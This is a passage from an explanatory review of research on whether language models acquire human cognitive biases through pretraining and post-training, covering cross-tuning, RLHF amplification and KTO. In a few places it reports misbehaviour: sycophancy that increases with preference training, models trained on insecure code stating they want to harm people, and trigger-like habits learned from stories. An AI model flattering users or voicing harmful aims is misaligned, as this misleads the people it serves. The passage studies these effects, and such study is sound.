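The trend towards humanlike preferences has not continued in models trained to reason. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 360 people on choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal player who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people.

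Neither group was much like people. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The conversational models were slightly more humanlike than the reasoning models overall, but they reacted more strongly than people to gain and loss wording and to the order of the options. The experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles. The researchers probably chose these because people tend not to maximise their payoff on them, so people's correlation with the ideal player might be higher on ordinary gambles.

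Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was much closer to the ideal player than the general version was, and slightly less like people. Both versions are post-trained, so this comparison is between two kinds of post-training.

Giving a model time to think did not have the same effect in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested seven models on 30 management decisions, each with and without something that biases people. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with thinking turned on and off. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or a reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with similar models that don't reason. All four comparisons showed slightly more bias with thinking, but the average difference of 0.031 was not statistically significant. The table gives the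 average score for each bias across all the models, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift in the human direction and −1 is the largest in the opposite direction.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Make estimates close to a number they have just seen | 0.16 |
| Availability | Overestimate how common something is if examples come to mind easily | −0.04 |
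| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing plan | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Care more about losses than about equal gains | −0.59 |

Only anchoring was clearly humanlike. Loss aversion has the most extreme score, but its five questions gave very different results, so the true average could be close to zero. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutrality, so they now err in the opposite direction. The experiment can't test this because it didn't include base models.

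The framing result seems to contradict the large humanlike framing effects that Chandramouli and Gernand found in six recent models. Those models chose between a sure option and a gamble, while Kraishan's rated management decisions on a scale, so the two tests may measure different things. The effect also varied within Chandramouli and Gernand's test. When models could read up to four cards with details such as cost and timing, GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 percentage points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so the fall in GPT-4.1's gap may partly reflect good reasons to choose the sure option.

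Surveys of many biases don't settle the question either. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and counted 17.8 to 57.3% of answers as biased, depending on the model. But some of those answers are reasonable. In one example, there are two people, an electrician and a therapist. One is wearing overalls and boots, and the other is wearing dress trousers and a shirt. The study counts it as a bias to say that the second person is the therapist, but this is the better guess, because electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do. Another answer counted as biased is taking 100 coins for certain over an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50, which a cautious person might sensibly do.

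The same model can avoid one human error and make another. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on a logic task that tests for confirmation bias, except when ChatGPT answered in Russian. But the models showed signs of the human availability bias when they judged how common different kinds of words are.

### How a model can gain a human bias and predict people worse

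Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning gave models human biases, and Binz and colleagues found that it made models worse at predicting people. Both can be true of the same model. The table shows how four imaginary models would score at predicting the participants' choices in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about 600 lives. Lower prediction scores are better.

| Model | Probability of sure choice, lives saved | Probability of sure choice, deaths | Framing gap | Prediction score |
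|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 0.56 |
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.69 |
| Exaggerated bias | 99% | 1% | 98 points | 1.16 |
| Right gap, wrong level | 95% | 45% | 50 points | 0.76 |

If tuning changed a model from the second row to the third, it would give the model a strong human bias but make it much worse at predicting people's choices, because its probabilities would be too extreme. The last model has exactly the same framing gap as people, but it predicts their choices worse than a coin toss because it overestimates how often they choose the sure option with either wording.

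Real models can be this extreme. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested almost always chose an altruistic option that only about half of people chose. A model that gave that option a 99.25% probability for every participant would score about 2.45, while a coin toss would score 0.69.

A bias can also be real and the right size but have little effect on the overall average. Most experiments in Psych-201 involve other things, such as learning from rewards or recognising words. If tuning improved a model's predictions for a few famous gambles and slightly worsened them for everything else, the average would get worse. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which post-training improved predictions for lotteries but worsened them in repeated games.

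Researchers could check this directly, because Psych-201 includes the moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues. They could measure omission bias in a base model and its post-trained version, then test how well each predicts people's answers to the same dilemmas. Binz and colleagues report only the average for moral judgment as a whole.

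## Do the biases come from pretraining or from post-training?

When a tuned model shows a bias that its base model lacks, tuning may have created the bias, for example because the people who wrote the training answers shared it. But the base model may have already learned the tendency from human text, and tuning may only have made it visible by teaching the model to answer questions. If tuning creates biases, two different base models should end up with similar biases after training on the same instruction data, whereas if tuning only reveals them, a base model should end up with much the same biases whichever instruction data it receives.

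A model could pick up a bias even from text that warns against it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a tuned Qwen model the abstracts of research reviews on loss aversion, then offered them gambles. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as equal gains. The models' loss aversion followed the estimate they had read, although the text described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they were partly following instructions. Text in a prompt may also affect a model differently from text in its training data.

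### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the two predictions with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each on two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2, the set used to tune the official version of OLMo, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. Flan, the set used for Flan-T5, covers over 1,000 language tasks in the form of single questions with answers. They trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. This gave them 12 tuned models.

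They chose OLMo and T5 because the scores of the official tuned versions had mostly moved in opposite directions. Instruction tuning had raised T5's certainty and belief bias scores, but OLMo's certainty score had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13, and its belief bias score on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32. OLMo's belief bias score had risen only on invalid arguments. This makes OLMo an exception to the pattern in the 2023 study. If swapping in Flan made OLMo's scores positive, the data would be the likely cause.

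The researchers measured 32 biases in each model. The certainty effect and belief bias came from the 2023 study, and the other 30 came from a collection of management decisions with 1,000 tests per bias. In one test of anchoring, a manager must decide what share of testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The treatment version begins with the question of whether the share should be more than 74%.

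Each model's 32 scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers divided the points into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction data, and compared how well each division fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score of 0 means a model is equally close to both groups.

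Averaged over the models, the silhouette score was 0.104 for groups with the same base model and 0.028 for groups with the same instruction data. Random groups scored 0.014. Only the division by base model was statistically significant. An algorithm that sorted the models into two clusters without any information about how they were made also scored 0.104.

For example, the six OLMo models scored between 0.32 and 0.66 on the framing effect, whichever data they had trained on, while the six T5 models scored between −0.06 and 0.29.

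The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining did have a stronger influence than instruction data, but both influences were weak. Grouping models by base gave a silhouette score of only 0.104, and models with the same base were on average about 11% closer together than models with different bases. The corresponding figure for instruction data was 4%. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios instead of average scores, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant.

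They repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This matches the first result, but six models are too few to rule out chance. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base model would have a 10% chance of being the best even if the base made no difference.

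### How far the conclusion reaches

The individual training runs show which of the original contrasts held up.

| Base model and instruction data | Certainty score in each run | Belief bias score on valid arguments in each run |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5, Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
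| T5, Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |

OLMo's lower certainty score did not replicate. When the researchers retrained OLMo on its original data, the three scores averaged zero, and their sign depended on the seed. The scores for belief bias on valid arguments support the researchers' conclusion much better, because all six were negative for OLMo and all six were positive for T5. But T5 also has a different architecture and is larger, so this doesn't prove that the pretraining text was responsible.

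The grouping analysis can't show whether tuning raises the level of bias. Suppose tuning added 0.3 to every model's framing score, regardless of the base model and the data. The distances between the models would stay the same, and so would the silhouette scores, even though tuning had created a large bias in all of them. The study explains why tuned models differ from one another, whereas the 2023 study compared tuned models with their bases, so the two can both be right.

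The training method may also have exaggerated the role of pretraining. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of additional ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The retrained T5 models recovered at least 85% of the official version's improvement on exam questions, but their belief bias on valid arguments averaged only 0.10, a fifth of the official Flan-T5's 0.50. The lighter training therefore probably understates how much bias full tuning can produce.

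Finally, the experiment varied only instruction data, so it provides little evidence about preference training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used DPO with several preference datasets on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and found that biases from pretraining largely persisted. Most of Mistral's scores did not change significantly. But these were social biases, such as associations between a dialect and certain jobs, and they may respond to training differently from biases in choice and reasoning.

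### Following one model through its training

Tests on the published versions of Olmo from each training stage give different results for different behaviours.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a choice as biased if the model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to test whether the model still gave its most common answer.

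The base model had a strong favourite on 17.8% of the questions. This rose to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Almost all of the increase came from favourites that disappeared when the situation changed, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. Favourites that remained rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

The instruction-tuned model's most stable favourites often matched the base model's. The base model answered "Monarch" to the butterfly question in 93% of attempts, and the instruction-tuned model did so every time. But when asked for a random number, the base model always chose 1, while the instruction-tuned model chose 42 in 73% of attempts. The instruction data included an example that asked for a random number and gave 42 as the answer.

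When the instruction-tuned model had a strong favourite answer, it matched the base model's favourite on 62% of the most stable questions and 21% of the least stable. Sharpening the base model's preferences would have kept the same favourites, so post-training must have done more than that. Vo and colleagues wrote their questions from examples in the instruction data, which probably makes the effect of instruction tuning look larger than it would on other questions. Repeating an answer is not in itself a human error, so the study is mainly useful for showing that both hypotheses can hold for different answers from the same model.

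Some differences from human behaviour appear before post-training. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models imagined everyday situations that evoke 15 emotions, then rated features such as how pleasant each situation was or how much effort it took. The models' ratings separated the emotions more sharply than people's did and varied less between situations that evoked the same emotion. Olmo 3 7B already had this pattern by the end of the additional training that precedes instruction tuning, and post-training did not change it. That training includes instruction data, though, so the pattern may not come from ordinary human text.

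Other tendencies appear only with preference training. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) wrote messages in which a user says a coin toss will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Heads and tails should be equally likely, but many post-trained models gave more probability to the side that led to the harmless task. This resembles wishful thinking, although Nguyen did not test people.

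In OLMo 3.1 32B, the tilt was close to zero in the base model and after instruction tuning, then rose sharply after DPO. A related reasoning model never developed the tilt, although it went through the same types of training. Its DPO data consisted of comparisons between solutions to reasoning problems, while the first model's consisted of comparisons between chat answers. The content of the comparisons therefore seems to matter more than the use of DPO.

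Sycophancy has a more mixed origin. In Olmo 3 7B, the increase in sycophancy Blank and colleagues found at the DPO stage persisted through reinforcement learning. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that instruction data also contribute. It measured how closely training texts matched a pattern of activity inside the model associated with sycophancy. Pretraining text leaned slightly away from the pattern, while instruction and preference data leaned slightly towards it.

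Gupta and colleagues found a faint version of the internal pattern behind cue-following in base models, and tuning made it three to five times stronger. This supports the idea that tuning brings out an existing tendency, but tuning also changed the pattern's direction, so it did more than amplify it.

Differences between tuned versions of the same base model are further evidence that post-training matters, since pretraining alone can't explain them. The chat and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B share a base, yet the reasoning version chose between gambles much more like an ideal player. Since neither DPO nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggests that the two versions diverged during instruction tuning. Similarly, in the Llama 3.1 comparison on moral dilemmas, the assistant had a strong omission bias, but a version trained on human choices did not.

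### Choosing a character

A base model learns to predict many kinds of writer, including careful experts, gamblers, flatterers and fictional robots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects one such character, the Assistant, and refines it. Their account is a version of the second hypothesis, but it also predicts that biases will come in groups, because training a model on one trait should also produce others that tend to occur with it in human text.

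In its strictest form, the account treats tuning as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | training answers) ∝ P(character) × P(training answers | character)

Suppose that a base model gives a cautious adviser a probability of 10% and a bold one 90%, and that the cautious adviser is twice as likely as the bold one to give each training answer. After ten answers, the odds are 1/9 × 2¹⁰, or about 114 to 1, in favour of the cautious adviser. If cautious advisers in the pretraining text also overvalue certainty, the tuned model will show the certainty effect, even though none of the ten answers mentioned a gamble. A base model that had learned different associations might acquire a different bias from the same data, as happened in the cross-tuning experiments. Marks and colleagues consider this strict view somewhat too strong, because tuning can sometimes teach a model new abilities.

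There is good evidence that tuning on one behaviour can change others. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have also produced statements about wanting to harm people. In Nguyen's coin test, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B favoured the harmless side by 8 percentage points. Further training on examples of reckless advice about sports or money reversed this, to 14 and 17 points respectively in favour of the harmful side, though the examples had nothing to do with coins.

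*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted patterns of internal activity from early versions of a base model that correspond to character traits. Adding these patterns to the finished assistant's activity still changed how strongly it expressed the traits. This shows that post-training reuses what the base model learned, but not that any particular reasoning error came from the base model.

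Errors that people don't make are harder for the account to explain. Marks and colleagues discuss assistants that say 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and a Claude model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. They attribute the first error to the limits of the underlying model, which may be unable to portray a competent character accurately. For the second, they suggest that the model predicts an Assistant that both treats easy yes-no questions as tricks and knows arithmetic. This second explanation might also account for some of the lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, but nobody has tested it.

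These explanations are plausible, but they make the account difficult to refute, because a humanlike error can count as a trait of the character and any other error as a poor portrayal of it. The Assistant is supposed to resemble a knowledgeable professional, who should make fewer of the classic reasoning mistakes than most people. To predict a particular bias, researchers would first need to show that the base model associates it with that kind of character.

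Tuning can also teach a model habits that probably belong to no character in its pretraining text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants further trained on stories pick up traits from the human characters they resemble. Many of these traits were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. The pretraining text is unlikely to have contained a character with that habit for tuning to select, so the assistants probably learned it from the stories.

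## Must a model trained on human judgments inherit human irrationality?

A typical assistant is trained on human text and human judgments, but it does not necessarily inherit people's mistakes. That depends on whether it learns how people choose, which answers they rate highly, or which standard they accept for a right answer.

### Choices, ratings and standards

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) illustrates human error with a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so that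 option can't be more probable.

A model that learned only from people's choices would get this wrong about as often as they do, because text prediction rewards matching the frequencies in the training data. Centaur, which was trained on participants' responses in psychology experiments, is a deliberate example.

Training on ratings rewards the answers that people prefer when they read them. Someone who thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller may still prefer an answer that explains why this is impossible, since recognising a good argument is often easier than thinking of it. So the model doesn't have to inherit a rater's mistake. But it may learn other things that raters reward, such as flattery or a confident tone, and these can produce errors that the raters would never make themselves.

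People can also accept a standard that they often fail to meet. Most people who get the Linda problem wrong would probably agree that a group can't be smaller than a part of itself. A developer can put that rule into an answer key, so that the model's reward doesn't depend on how many people follow it. But the key may be wrong, or there may be no key. For example, a model trained to pass the bias test by Knipper and colleagues would learn to ignore that electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do.

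### When errors cancel out

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings, which estimate strength from past results. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. When they nearly always played their most probable move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

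Choosing the most probable move was essential. A model that imitates a group perfectly and picks moves at random from its predictions will do as well as the group's average, which can't be better than the best member. Always taking the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. Each blunder gets only 10% of the vote, so the model always plays the best move even though most players miss it.

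Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move. Most of this benefit came from a small number of positions, and in some positions the gain was over 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who does. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't supply ideas that none of the players had. As evidence, the researchers found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. But stronger players also agree more often on good moves, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean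 more shared mistakes.

A yes-no question shows the difference between slips and shared mistakes. Suppose 101 people answer it independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose the question is misleading, as the Linda problem is, and each person has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people will make a wrong majority even more likely.

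Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on the writing of 100 simulated experts, who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at the normal temperature. The test favoured the most probable answer because the researchers had chosen each expert's false beliefs at random, so few experts shared the same one.

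Abreu and colleagues point out that real misconceptions are often shared. A model can sometimes overcome those too. In another experiment, the simulated experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew. Each expert knew at most 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model became accurate. If the people who understand a subject write most of the text about it, their answer can be the most common one in the training data even if most of the population would get it wrong. The Linda problem may be an example, because people who write about it are usually explaining the mistake. A model could learn the right answer from them and still fail on an unfamiliar problem with the same structure.

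Ratings benefit less from this kind of selection. People choose what to write about, but developers assign prompts to raters, so those who understand a subject won't supply most of the ratings on it unless the developer arranges that. Raters may also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' judgments during a session. If long shifts made all raters prefer shorter answers, for instance, hiring more people for the same shifts wouldn't cancel the error.

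### How a mild preference becomes a habit

RLHF can make a model almost always act on a small shared preference, as in the earlier example of a 60% preference with a reward gap of about 0.41 (ln 1.5). If that preference is for a confident answer over an equally good hesitant one, training to the optimum multiplies the starting odds of the confident answer by 1.5^(1/β). The result therefore also depends on how often the model gave the confident answer before RLHF.

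| Probability of the confident answer before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |

When the starting odds are equal, β has the same effect on the raters' votes as temperature has on the chess models' predictions. Lowering β gives the majority more weight, which removes errors if the majority is right and reinforces them if it is wrong. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty. Even if raters split 51% to 49%, the model that maximises reward always gives the majority's answer.

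Xiao and colleagues also show that the optimum reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model finds both answers equally likely. The second condition rarely holds. When they generated pairs of answers with a version of Llama 2 7B, the reference model usually assigned nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because longer answers generally have lower total probabilities. The case in the table's first row is therefore an exception in practice, and the probabilities the model starts with can matter as much as the raters' preferences.

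In a simulation by Horter and colleagues, training amplified the bias in preference labels and nearly eliminated the minority answer. They used questions about 29 biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer, and generated labels that favored the biased answer 75% of the time. Before training, Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary reward-model training and reinforcement learning, it did so only 1.8% of the time, although 25% would have matched the labels. When the labels were evenly split, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time. Every question was designed to trigger a bias, so real preference data would probably have a weaker effect.

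But amplification doesn't always exaggerate a human bias. The certainty effect is a difference between answers to two questions, and training amplifies the raters' preference on each question separately. Suppose raters compare advice to take the $3,000 with advice to take the $4,000 gamble, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The table shows two possible groups of raters.

| Raters who prefer $3,000 when it is certain | Raters who prefer $3,000 when its chance is 25% | Raters' bias score | Model's bias score, β = 0.1 |
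|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In the first group, certainty changes which option most raters prefer, and the tuned model almost always changes its recommendation to match. In the second group, most raters prefer the $3,000 either way, so the model nearly always recommends it and the bias almost disappears from its answers. Amplification therefore exaggerates a bias most clearly when the bias changes the majority's preference.

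### Inferring what people want from flawed choices

A developer could try to work out what raters value and train the model on that, instead of on their verdicts. The usual approach assumes that people tend to choose better options but make random mistakes, as in the noisy-choice formula for the certainty effect:

P(chooses option a) ∝ exp(k × value of a)

Here k measures how reliable the person is. Researchers call this model noisy or Boltzmann rationality. With two options and k = 1, it is the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to fit reward models.

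This formula allows for careless mistakes but has no term for a bias that raters share, so it counts the bias as part of the value. In the example of the two equally good answers, it implies that the confident answer is better by 0.41. The data would fit just as well if the answers were equally good and raters had a bias of 0.41 towards confidence. Assuming that raters are less reliable doesn't solve the problem. When Horter and colleagues set this reliability to other fixed values between 0.1 and 1, the trained model still gave the unbiased answer only about 2% of the time.

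Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a combination of values and a planner, which is whatever process turns those values into actions, including any biases. They then suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. At least three explanations will always fit:

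- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person has the opposite values and always picks the worst option according to them.
- The person has no values and simply behaves this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists normally reject absurd ones, does not rule out these three, absurd as they sound. All three are among the simplest available, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, because each can be built from the person's behaviour with a few extra instructions. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the observer finds the realistic explanation, reversing both the values and the planner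 gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is an informal argument, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic explanation. The rest of the result still shows that an observer needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that watching more behaviour can't supply that assumption. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

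An algorithm that assumes the right bias can learn more about a person's goals from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and tested how well an algorithm could infer their goals. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so the algorithm can't infer this preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges.

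There were four possible sets of goals, so an algorithm that hadn't seen the driver would give the true set a probability of 25%. Watching the far-sighted driver barely improved on that. Watching the most short-sighted driver raised the typical probability to about 50%, as long as the algorithm knew the driver was short-sighted. In a separate set of abstract decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality the researchers tested could improve the algorithm's inferences, if present to the right degree.

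Mistaking a bias for random noise had the opposite effect. Suppose someone takes a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An algorithm that assumes people are rational apart from random errors will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one, or more. In the simulations, this mistake could make the algorithm's conclusions worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to avoid this.

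The same reasoning applies to ratings. If developers knew that raters give confident answers a bonus of 0.41, they could interpret a 60% preference for the confident answer as a tie, and an even split as evidence that the hesitant answer was better. But it is hard to establish that the 0.41 is a bias, because confident answers may also be clearer, and developers can't separate the two explanations using the comparisons alone. Chan, Critch and Dragan avoided this problem by creating the biases themselves.

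### Human biases inside the training formula

Human irrationality could also enter through the training formula itself. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that common training methods already contain a version of prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as the amount of money they have now:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

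In experiments with money, a loss of $100 typically counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100, and a gain of $200 only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100.

KTO, which stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains a model on individual answers that carry a label of good or bad. For each answer, it defines z as log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of this quantity over the model's own answers. The method then assigns a value to each labelled answer and adjusts the model to make these values as large as possible:

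value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β × (z − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, steepest at the reference point and nearly flat far from it. When β × (z − z₀) reaches 5, for instance, the curve is less than 3% as steep as at the reference point, so such an answer has almost no further effect on the model. This resembles people's declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses. The weights λ_D and λ_U can make the method more sensitive to bad answers than to good ones, as in loss aversion.

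Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, a standard algorithm for RLHF, belong to a family they call human-aware losses. They suggest that these methods work well partly because they reflect human biases. The gains and losses in the formula are changes in the probability of an answer, not outcomes the model chooses between, so the result doesn't show that preference training builds loss aversion into a model. The value function determines how strongly each example counts, but the labels determine which answers become more likely, so KTO will teach a model to take the $4,000 gamble if the labels always mark it as the good answer.

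The family is also defined loosely enough to include methods without any loss aversion, because its value functions only have to stay level or rise as z increases. KTO itself weights good and bad answers equally by default. After adjusting for the number of each, the researchers found that it was usually best to give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, whereas people's loss aversion gives more weight to losses than to gains.

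The humanlike curve can even make a model more accurate. Replacing DPO with KTO raised a tuned Mistral model's accuracy on school maths problems from 40% to 53.5%, but KTO reached only 42% with a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on psychology. Some examples have the wrong label, and the flat ends of the curve reduce the effect of examples that strongly conflict with the model's current predictions. The researchers also say that people almost certainly don't judge text in the same way as money.

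*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extends the argument to probabilities. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. The paper proves that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one training step can change the probability of a word, is a special case of a method that imitates this distortion. The researchers' own version, which adjusts the clipping and regularly updates the reference model, also worked for maths problems with checkable answers. With it, they could generate new training answers up to 64 times less often without making the model worse. A program checks these answers, so there is no human perception to imitate, and the method's success here suggests that it helps for more general mathematical reasons.

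The experiments in both papers measured skills such as instruction following and mathematical reasoning, not choices between gambles. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same labels twice, once with the S-shaped curve and once with a straight line, and compare the two versions' certainty and framing scores.

The choice of formula may still affect which human errors a model picks up. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree, DPO can leave the minority's answer more likely than the majority's if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. This happens in the last row of the first table, where the confident answer reaches only 37%. KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards the majority's answer in such cases, which helps when the minority labels are mistakes but teaches the model the majority's error when the majority is wrong.

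### Is the inheritance inevitable?

The argument that models must inherit human irrationality is strongest for questions without an answer key. Raters' judgments are then the main evidence of what a good answer is, so a bias that most raters share can't be distinguished from quality. Collecting more ratings makes the model more likely to learn the bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no analysis of the ratings alone can remove it. AI judges may not solve the problem, because they also learned from people. Even when answers can be checked, people choose the problems and write the answer keys, so human biases can still affect training.

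But developers don't have to rely on ratings alone. They can test whether a model contradicts itself without knowing which of its answers is right. Switching between the $3,000 and the $4,000 is a contradiction of this kind, however much risk people should take. Raters also don't always reward mistakes. In the sycophancy study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers usually preferred a well-explained correction.

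Some post-trained models have also avoided mistakes that most people make. ChatGPT-4 solved nearly all the puzzles that most people got wrong, and leading reasoning models choose between gambles much as an ideal player would. So a model trained partly on human feedback need not make the same errors as people. Human ratings alone might not have produced these models, though, because their developers may also have trained them on problems with known answers.

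Horter and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. Human biases are often shortcuts that save time and effort, and language models don't work under the same limits. This is a good argument that models don't need the shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they won't learn them. A model can copy the result of a shortcut from its training data even if it would gain nothing by taking the shortcut.

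The evidence suggests that preference training tends to pass on, and can strengthen, errors that most raters share in their ratings, unless the reference model or another part of training counteracts them. It has no comparable tendency to pass on raters' random mistakes, or mistakes they make in their own choices but don't reward in a model's answers.

Correcting the shared errors means deciding which judgments are errors, and people don't always agree on that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, whose gambles produce a switch like the one between $3,000 and $4,000. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that their biases hide, but they acknowledge that it can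 be paternalistic for a model to overrule what people said.

That worry is small for the Linda problem, where a one-sentence proof settles the answer. It is larger for the gambles, because consistency rules out switching but a person could consistently prefer either the $3,000 or the $4,000. A developer who wants a model to give consistent advice still has to ask people how much risk they want to take.

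## Can the errors be removed by training or prompting?

Developers can try to correct these errors by changing the ratings, the reward, the training examples or the prompt. Training has usually worked better than prompting in tests so far, but most of the training experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the one that corrected raters' biases used simulated raters.

### Giving biased ratings less weight

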